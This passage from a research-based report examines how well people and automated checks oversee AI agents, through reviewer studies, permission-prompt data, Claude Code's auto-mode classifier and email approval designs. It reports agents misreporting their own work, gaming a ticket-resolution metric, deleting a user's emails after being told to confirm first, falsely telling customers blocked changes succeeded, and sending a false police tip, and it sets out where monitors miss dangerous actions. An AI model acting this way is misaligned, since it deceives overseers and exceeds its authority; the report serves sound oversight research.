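Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that combined the Specification with the full record. Selecting a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and highlighted the evidence on the screenshot. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the result was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

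Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four in this interface and four in a version of the ordinary Magentic-UI layout. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could search the web freely. They said whether each result was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| | Ordinary layout | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
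| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when they correctly found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g measures the size of a difference relative to how much results vary. For two separate sets of results, the formula is:

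g = J × (mean with the new interface − mean with the ordinary layout) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how far individual results typically lie from their average, and J is a correction that shrinks the estimate slightly for small samples. When participants correctly found an error, they took about 41 seconds less with the new interface, and s was about 62 seconds. Dividing −41 by 62 gives about −0.67, and the correction brings it to −0.65, with the minus sign meaning less time. The researchers treated 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

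The widely quoted −0.65 applies only to errors that people found. Over all tasks, people saved 12 seconds, a small effect. For accuracy, the 95% confidence interval (a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could have made people moderately worse or much better. For confidence in missed errors, the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the effect could have been anywhere from almost zero to huge.

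A detection rate is easier to interpret here than overall accuracy. The reported percentages and averages work out at the following counts:

| | Ordinary layout | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The detection rate was 54% with both interfaces. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms, which lowered the false-alarm rate from 8% to zero. That would save a reviewer some wasted effort but would not stop any more wrong refunds.

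People using the new interface were also more confident when they missed an error (4.82) than when they caught one (4.23). With the ordinary layout, the two figures were almost equal. A company that asked its reviewers how sure they felt could therefore be more reassured by reviews that missed errors than by reviews that caught them.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the column of green check marks may have contributed to this false confidence. One participant accepted the result because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense to them. Another was more suspicious and complained that a check mark made the system look "100% confident".

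The shop's reviewer would probably catch less than 54% of errors. Participants spent nearly four minutes on each answer, about twice as long as the reviewer could spend on each email, and many redid the agent's task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life. Half of the answers were wrong, compared with 2% of the refund agent's emails, and the research on vigilance found that people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

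### Silent errors in code that passed its checks

The other experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), compared silent errors with visible ones. The researchers asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code, which had to pass an automatic test called a pre-merge check before the participant could submit it. The introduction warned that the check covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

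| Condition | The agent's code | Pre-merge check | How a person could find the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Passes | There is no error |
| Silent error | Wrong | Passes | Read the code or test the right requirement |
| Visible failure | Wrong | Fails | Read the comment beside the failed check |

Each participant worked under every condition twice, in two rounds of three tasks. Unlike the Magentic-UI participants, they judged the agent's work directly instead of reading a long record of how the agent had produced it. They readily recognised that the code was wrong when the check failed, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors (39%).

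Participants were usually confident even when they hadn't fixed a silent error, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such cases (79%). In the opening round, average confidence was 4.30 when people had fixed the error and 4.12 when they hadn't. That difference is far too small for a manager to use in deciding which work to check again.

The time people spent on a task was a better clue to whether they had caught the silent error. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra five minutes fixing the error, so a slower review might not have caught more. People also spent 62% of the time not typing when they caught the error, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, which could look like idleness on a dashboard that measures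 activity.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants caught one silent error and missed the other. On a five-point scale, they rated their checking almost one point higher on average for the task in which they caught the error. These ratings can be compared only within one person, since someone who always gives high ratings isn't necessarily more careful than someone who gives low ones.

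### Checking the wrong thing

In 65 of the 71 cases where people missed a silent error, they had gone beyond the compulsory test by running the code, rereading the requirements or asking the agent questions. Usually, their checks could not have revealed the error.

One of the tasks resembles the shop's problem. The agent had to write code that added up a customer's charges, allowing for refunds and cancellations, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero and the faulty code would return $50. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't expose it.

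Dissanayake and colleagues followed each silent error through the stages of finding it. The last column shows the share of cases from the previous stage that reached the current one.

| Stage | Cases | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All silent errors | 71 | |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that showed the error | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 | 86% |
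| Fixed the error | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more errors without going through these stages. The shares multiply in the same way as the conditions for effective oversight, so 0.56 × 0.88 × 0.86 × 0.87 comes to about 37%, or 26 of 71. By far the largest loss came when people had to decide what to check. Five people produced evidence of the error but failed to see its significance, much like a person who opens the order, reads the date and still confirms the refund.

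Some participants left the choice of checks to the agent. One copied the task's instructions back to it and asked it to handle unusual cases. Another asked it to write tests and then ran them. Dissanayake and colleagues don't object to this in principle, but a person who delegates the tests still has to understand what they cover. An agent that overlooked the return deadline when granting a refund may well overlook it again when checking the refund.

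Beginners fixed 17% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many they fixed. If the same is true in customer service, the shop should choose a reviewer who knows its refund rules well rather than one who is used to working with agents.

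People also improved after seeing their results. The share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though their confidence hardly changed. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but their checks more often targeted the requirements, and they understood the evidence better. Practice could explain part of this gain, and people who have just learned that an experiment contains hidden mistakes will look for more of them.

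The average was 39%, but participants fixed 75% of the errors in the billing task and only 8% in another. A different set of mistakes could easily have produced a much higher or lower average, so 39% is not a reliable estimate of how often people detect silent errors in general.

### A short-lived effect of visible failures

A visible failure might make people more careful with the agent's next piece of work. In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled that finding an invented article among an AI's citations had "snapped me out of it". The experiment offered some support for this, depending on how soon the next error came:

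- When a silent error came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24, or 50%.
- When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, or 9%.

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They suggest that a failure briefly restores attention, and that attention may lapse again after a single success.

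That conclusion is plausible but weakly supported. Only six people had a correct task in between. When the silent error came before the visible failure in a round, participants fixed it 39% of the time, so the 50% rate is only a modest improvement. The 9% rate is more surprising, because if the effect had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. Chance, or something else about those six people, may account for much of the gap.

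Even on a generous reading, the effect would help the shop little. If 2% of the agent's emails are wrong and most of those errors are silent, the reviewer will see long runs of apparently correct work between visible failures. An effect that disappears after one success would therefore be absent almost all the time.

### Serious failures may be the hardest to notice

Experiments use errors that researchers have chosen or already know about. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong in ordinary use by analysing 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI. They used a language model to help sort the complaints and identified 6,623 cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect or want. These fell into 23 categories, including ignoring instructions, exceeding the agent's authority and continuing without making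 progress.

In about 10% of the instances, agents misreported their own actions. One agent claimed to have updated 15 files, but the user later found that it hadn't updated one of them. Another user measured a customer support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets, and the agent learned to mark tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. A reviewer who saw only the dashboard total would have taken this for an improvement.

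The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios for five of the categories and rated how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across all 23 categories, users tended to expect the more serious failures to be harder to notice. The rank correlation was −0.61, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly reversed and 0 means they are unrelated. Bypassing a security control and taking a major step without asking were among the failures rated both serious and hard to notice.

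These are opinions about scenarios, so they don't show how many such failures a reviewer would miss. People may also judge a failure to be more serious because it is hidden. Those who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did those who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. This may be because experience teaches people what to look for, or because people can only report the failures they noticed.

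People also miss many kinds of failure when they rely on memory. Before reading any scenarios, participants described a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example that counted as one of these failures, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 categories. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it had experienced it. The shop will probably learn more about how its agent goes wrong by showing its reviewer examples than by asking what they remember.

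The Reddit communities were mostly about coding or technical use of AI, and people tend to post about failures they have noticed. Unnoticed errors in customer emails are therefore likely to be underrepresented.

### Deciding in advance what to look for

The biologists whom Passi and Singh observed found it easier to judge an agent's work when they knew what a correct analysis should look like. One task was to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so the lead researcher plotted the two front legs as separate lines. If the lines didn't rise and fall in turn, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He could see this in seconds without reading the agent's code.

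The plot couldn't reveal every error. One programming language the lab used numbers items from zero, and another numbers them from one. If an agent passes data between them without adjusting for this, every label is off by one frame of video. The code still runs, the lines still alternate, and the graph still looks plausible, so a scientist has to check separately that the labels match the video. A good visual check is quick because it tests one thing, and the reviewer needs to know which errors it can't reveal.

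Passi and Singh call watching for signs during the work "real-time monitoring", although the laboratory team usually examined finished runs. They contrast it with auditing and steering. Auditing is reconstructing what an agent did, as in the case of the single fly, and steering is setting instructions and limits before the agent starts.

Steering can prevent some errors before they reach a reviewer, but a person has to anticipate them. The biologists disagreed about how much of their method to include in an agent's instructions. A minimal version gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal version added intermediate steps and other help. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal version, but the maximal version cost more to run. The project's supervisor also worried that very detailed instructions would "smuggle a solution" into what was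 supposed to be a test of the agent.

The shop has no reason to withhold the 30-day rule from its agent, since it isn't testing the agent's ingenuity. But it can't list every unusual case, and trying to would mean doing much of the work it had hoped to delegate. These observations come from one laboratory and a few selected cases. They show how errors escape notice, but not how often, or whether one way of checking catches more errors than another.

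### When the review comes months later

In all of the experiments, a person saw the agent's work soon after it was done. In practice, review can come much later. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model had been generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

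The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But 81 days is much longer than the three days the shop has to stop a refund and the 30-day limit on Copilot's activity history.

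## Approving actions before they happen

Requiring approval before an agent acts gives a person the chance to catch a mistake beforehand instead of weeks later. Coding agents usually ask for approval through a permission prompt, which appears before the agent runs a command. An email agent can instead save its reply as a draft for a person to send. Nearly all the evidence on whether people catch mistakes at this point comes from permission prompts, so applying it to email drafts is an inference.

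### What a permission prompt shows

In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to the company's *Choose a permission mode*. The user sees the proposed action and accepts or refuses it.

Approval prompts differ in how much information they give the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys the designs and finds that the barest ones show "Allow this action?" with no context, so the user has to guess. Most products show the raw command on a single line, which a programmer can often judge but other people typically can't. Previews of file changes and plans in ordinary language are more informative, but products show them for file edits and whole plans, not for single commands.

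Even a programmer can't always tell what a short command will do. Approving a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever the script contains, though the prompt looks routine. This example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (a few reports involved both).

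At the online shop, a prompt might read "issue refund, order 4471, $240". The reviewer could accept or refuse it, but would have to open the order to find the purchase date. If the developer added "bought 5 months ago, limit 30 days" to the prompt, the reviewer would only have to compare two numbers.

### An email draft that waits for a person

AgentMail, a company that provides email inboxes for AI agents, describes a draft procedure in AgentMail's *How do I build a human-in-the-loop workflow?* and AgentMail's *Drafts*. At the shop, it would work like this:

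1. The agent writes a reply and saves it as a draft with the label "needs-approval". The software can fill in the recipient and subject from the customer's message.
2. An approval screen collects the drafts with that label from all the shop's inboxes.
3. The reviewer reads the draft, edits it if necessary, and sends or deletes it.
4. Sending turns the draft into an ordinary message. The approval tool removes the label, which would otherwise stay on the sent email.

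This procedure protects the shop only if the agent can't send email by itself. Every program that uses AgentMail has a key, a code that identifies the program and determines what it may do. AgentMail advises giving the agent a key that can create, read and update drafts but lacks three permissions: message_send, message_reply and draft_send. If the key lacked only the first two, the agent could still save a draft and then send it. Scheduling a draft also requires draft_send, so the agent can't avoid review by scheduling an email for later. Only the approval tool's key should have draft_send.

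Telling an agent to wait for approval is a much weaker safeguard than withholding the permission it needs to act, because the agent may not follow the instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

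The approval screen can still mislead the reviewer. AgentMail's software returns drafts one page at a time, and its count covers only the current page, so a screen that relies on that count could show 20 drafts waiting when there are 90. An agent with permission to update drafts could also change one after the reviewer has read it, so the approval tool should check that it is sending the version the reviewer saw.

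A more serious gap for the shop is that saving the email as a draft doesn't hold back the refund. If the agent has already told the payment system to return $240, the reviewer is only approving the email about it. The shop would need the same separation for payments, so that the agent can propose a refund but only the approval tool can issue it.

### How often people say yes

Users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93% and attributed approval fatigue to constant clicking.

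A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 2% of the shop's 200 daily drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer will approve 196 of them, or 98%, while a reviewer who doesn't look will approve all 200. A manager who saw a 97% approval rate couldn't tell whether the reviewer had refused all four bad drafts and two good ones, or had refused six good drafts and let every mistake through.

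People treat plans differently from commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That is plausible, since a plan describes the whole task in ordinary language and appears far less often. But people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

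Many people get rid of the prompts altogether, which is stronger evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows certain shell commands in advance. Many of these rules are very broad, such as one that allows any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Users describe similar habits themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. They could choose more than one answer:

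| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve them by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. These accounts are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that they understate the share of people who have become less careful. The last answer suggests that people try to save their attention for risky requests, but a survey can't show whether they recognise those requests.

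### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested this in an experiment it reported in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

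The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the automated check blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked only 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
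|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company used both the check and a human reviewer, and stopped a command whenever either objected, it would stop 943 commands instead of 937, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person reviewing only the 116 commands that got past the check would catch about 5% of them.

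That is below the overall rate of 13.6%. People would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands if their catches had been unrelated to the check's. The commands the check missed were apparently harder for people too, so a company can't assume that either will catch what the other misses. However, the post doesn't give the number of different commands the vendor used, and a few repeated ones could account for much of this pattern.

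People also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This resembles the decline that Mackworth found among people watching for rare signals. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since the post doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random. If some testers worked through prompts much faster than others, the people who reached the fiftieth prompt may have been less careful from the start.

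The shop's reviewer would reach the fiftieth draft after an hour and forty minutes at two minutes each, and sooner if they were skimming.

A permission prompt meets most of the conditions for correcting an error. It shows the action, lets the person refuse it and waits for an answer. The testers still approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so the main reason must be that they failed to read the command or recognise the danger.

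### Why 13.6% may not apply elsewhere

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database, so a developer whose own work was at risk might well read more carefully. But people often take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The result is good evidence that people can overlook an obvious danger in a long series of prompts, though the rate could be quite different in real work.

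Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. In the same post, Anthropic says organisations adopting auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase).

The post's most important omission is the false-alarm rate, or how many harmless commands the check or the testers blocked in the experiment. Without that figure, the 89% can't show that the check can distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones.

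In March, Anthropic reported both kinds of error for an earlier version of the check. The check works in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model assesses it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

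The first column comes from 10,000 real actions in Anthropic employees' sessions. The second stage cut the number blocked from about 850 to about 40, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions. The second column is based on only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" may not mean that the agent can overwrite the project's shared history. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the check toward a bad decision.

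### When the user's permission is unclear

An independent test found much higher error rates of both kinds. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. For each task, an answer key defined what the agent was allowed to change. The researchers recorded every action that reached the automated check.

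| Agent | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each check covered only its own agent's actions, so the table can't be used to rank the checks. In this test, Claude Code's check blocked 46% of unauthorised actions and 37% of authorised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

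The main reason was that the requests left out the rules. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but that limit wasn't in the request. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the check approved the deletion. Of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three agents, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

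Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits and reran the checks on the same actions. For Claude Code, the share of unauthorised actions approved fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of authorised actions blocked fell from 42% to 2%. The starting figures differ from those in the table because the check's results can vary between runs. The added sentences came from the answer key, so these results are for a user who states every relevant rule. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits in their instructions, none of them proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs.

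Anthropic's experiment and this test measure different abilities. Anyone who reads a clearly dangerous command properly can see that it is wrong, but deleting a colleague's files is wrong only if the user didn't intend it. The user knows what they intended, while the check has to infer it. An attentive person may therefore add more in ambiguous cases than the 6 extra catches in Anthropic's experiment suggest, though neither study tested that.

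The coffee machine refund is more like the deleted files, because only the return policy and the order date make it wrong. Yang and colleagues found that giving a check more facts didn't reduce its misses when it lacked the rules. In a separate comparison of several models, where the rules were explicit, adding the results of the agent's earlier lookups cut misses from 9% to 2%. The shop should therefore give an automated check both the return policy and the order record.

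### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval and auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live service's database.

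Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. With auto mode, the share was 2.4%. People in these sessions were doing their own work with real consequences, which is an advantage of this comparison, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment about which method is safer.

People and the check judged the same commands in the experiment, but in real use people chose their own mode. Those doing the riskiest work may have preferred to approve each action. Their sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if manual approval worked as well as the check.

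Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one method seem safer when both are equally safe. Suppose each method has 1,000 sessions, five of which involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 80 manual sessions, including all five harmful ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 6.3%. If they flag 200 auto mode sessions, again including all five, the rate is 2.5%. These figures would nearly match Anthropic's. The post doesn't give the number of sessions in each group or how often the systems flagged each kind.

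Anthropic still recommends that a person review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service. This is consistent with the experiment if the reviews are rare and careful. The testers' results came from long runs of prompts, most of which presumably needed no thought. Someone who approves one database change a week is in a very different position, though Anthropic hasn't published a detection rate for that kind of review.

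In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

### Approvals in plain language

Yan studied people more like the shop's reviewer, who probably doesn't write software. In an online experiment, 113 adults who didn't work in the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant's 18 actions included 11 that were necessary for the tasks and 7 that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient.

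The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and about 6% of the necessary ones, so they were clearly telling the two apart. Each person spent an average of 142 seconds in total on these decisions, or roughly eight seconds per action.

That detection rate is more than four times that in Anthropic's experiment, but the tasks were very different. There were only 18 prompts, they were easier to understand, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. Some of the unrequested actions were also a matter of taste. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

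Another 44 people had help from a model that reviewed each action first. It let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. People still approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time. The model left the final decision to a person, whereas Claude Code's automated check can block an action itself.

A third group of 35 participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when prompted, and they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, so a reviewer's sense of control is a poor indicator of how many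 mistakes they stop.

### How often an agent should stop

If people catch fewer mistakes when they see more prompts, asking less often could help. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out how to place checks so that a person and an agent finish a task as quickly as possible. They first watched eight people use agents for five tasks each. Most looked at the result, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

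The model turns this sequence into an expected time. Suppose the person has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j:

T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [t_diagnose + t_correct + t_redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, where the first error might be. Diagnosis covers the steps from i + 1 to m, and redoing covers the steps from m to j. V is the expected time still needed from a given step if all later checks come at the best points. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, then:

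- P(no error) = p^(j − i)
- P(first error at m) = p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p)

There is always a check at the last step, and the software works backwards from there to find the best place for each earlier check.

For example, suppose a task has 16 steps, each step takes 10 seconds to redo, each check takes 10 seconds, and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 15 steps, which takes 150 seconds. If the person also checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only three steps, which takes 30 seconds. The extra check saves two minutes of rework, but it would have wasted 10 seconds if the first four steps had been right.

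The best number of checks therefore depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model recommended checking almost every step when accuracy per step was 70% or lower. The number of checks fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% there was only one, at the end.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The average time fell from 265 to 229 seconds, a saving of 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred the extra checks. The benefit depended on where the agent went wrong:

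| Position of the error | Effect of extra checks on total time |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Each check also took 38% less time on average, because people only had to consider the most recent steps.

This is good evidence that a few well-placed checks can save time on long tasks. The model measures only time, so it doesn't show that these checks prevent more harm. The model also assumes that a person who checks a wrong result will recognise the error, but participants in the small preliminary study failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials, and most of Anthropic's testers missed a clearly dangerous command.

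The agent also can't always redo a step. If the shop's agent handles 98% of emails correctly and each one takes four steps, its accuracy per step is about 99.5%. Under the model, the best choice would probably be one check at the end, but by then the agent has already sent the email and may have issued the refund. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes can cost money or do irreversible damage, and suggest that future versions include compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

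Whether checking refunds saves money depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. If 2% of the shop's refunds are wrong and each mistake costs $240, the expected loss is $4.80 per refund. A two-minute check by a reviewer earning $24 an hour costs 80 cents, so it saves money only if the reviewer catches more than about 17% of the mistakes (80/480). At the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers, the check would prevent an average of 65 cents in losses per refund, which is less than it costs. At the 59.6% rate in Yan's experiment, it would prevent $2.86.

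## How copying a manager on an agent's emails works

Holding refunds for approval makes customers wait for a reviewer. Copying a manager avoids the wait, because the agent's email goes straight to the customer and the manager gets a copy. AgentMail calls this the simplest way to keep a person involved. In its sample email, the agent writes "I've processed your refund..." to a customer, with a manager's address in the CC field. The manager "can step in if something looks wrong".

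### One refund email, two inboxes

At 9:00 on Monday, the customer with the five-month-old coffee machine writes to the online shop. The agent looks up the order, tells the payment provider to return $240 and writes a reply promising the refund. Its software then sends AgentMail a single request containing the reply and the addresses of the customer and the manager. AgentMail delivers the message to both, and the customer has it by 9:01. AgentMail also adds the message to the thread that holds the customer's original email, as its *Messages* explains.

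The manager opens the copy at two in the afternoon. Even at 9:01, the email would already have been sent, and it has no button for stopping anything. To step in, the manager has to open the order, see that it is five months old, ask the payment provider to cancel the refund, and write to the customer to take back the promise. The manager has time for this only if the shop delays its payments.

Stopping the agent requires a separate tool. Nylas, another company whose software lets agents send email, recommends a kill switch, a setting outside the agent that blocks its outgoing email within ten seconds but lets it keep reading incoming mail. Without a kill switch, the agent could grant another refund while the manager is still correcting the one for the coffee machine.

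The email also contains no request for the manager. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), the technical standard for email, describes CC recipients as people who should receive a message "though the content of the message may not be directed at them". The agent writes the refund email for the customer, so the manager has to think of asking whether it is right.

### What the copy shows and leaves out

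A copy shows the email's exact wording, including any amount or promise, along with the recipient and the time. Because it is the sent message itself, it is better evidence of what the customer read than a dashboard summary. A manager can catch a rude reply, a wrong name or a discount the shop never offers.

A copied email doesn't show the data the agent consulted. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested the effect of this on a simulated refund desk, where the agent was supposed to check that each order was eligible before paying. The test inserted single faults into correct runs, such as a refund issued without that check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply to the customer unchanged. An AI model that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When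 the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

The judge in that test was software, but a person couldn't tell two identical emails apart either. A manager copied on the emails could do better only by knowing something they don't contain, such as when the customer bought the machine. Wrong amounts should be easier to spot. When Mohammadi let a language model run the refund desk, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had actually paid. A manager might therefore question a $2,400 refund for a coffee machine, but a $240 refund made after the return deadline would look ordinary.

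Copied emails also don't show the manager what the agent does outside email. "I've processed your refund" reads the same whether the payment went through, failed or went through twice. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 current AI models on 41 tasks in simulated companies. The test software blocked every change the agents attempted, and in most tasks it notified the agents. In 290 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer (13%), the agent made a false claim about its actions or the company's records. Typically, it told a customer or colleague that a blocked change had gone through.

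In one of the refund tasks, the company's instructions told the agent to say that a request was with Finance, although nobody had sent it there. A manager who read that sentence in a copied email would have to ask Finance to find out that it was false. The researchers built a trap into each task, so the 13% figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

An agent can also send the email and the refund instruction together, before it learns whether the refund succeeded. If the refund fails, the customer is misinformed, but Sadon and colleagues didn't count this as a false claim because the agent couldn't yet have known.

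Agents leave out a lot even when writing for their supervisors. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) gave the same observer either the agents' reports or the full record of their work on 37 programming tasks, then asked the same questions about the tasks. The share of information the observer could recover was 40.7 percentage points lower with the reports. An email to a customer probably leaves out more, because it has a narrower purpose than a progress report.

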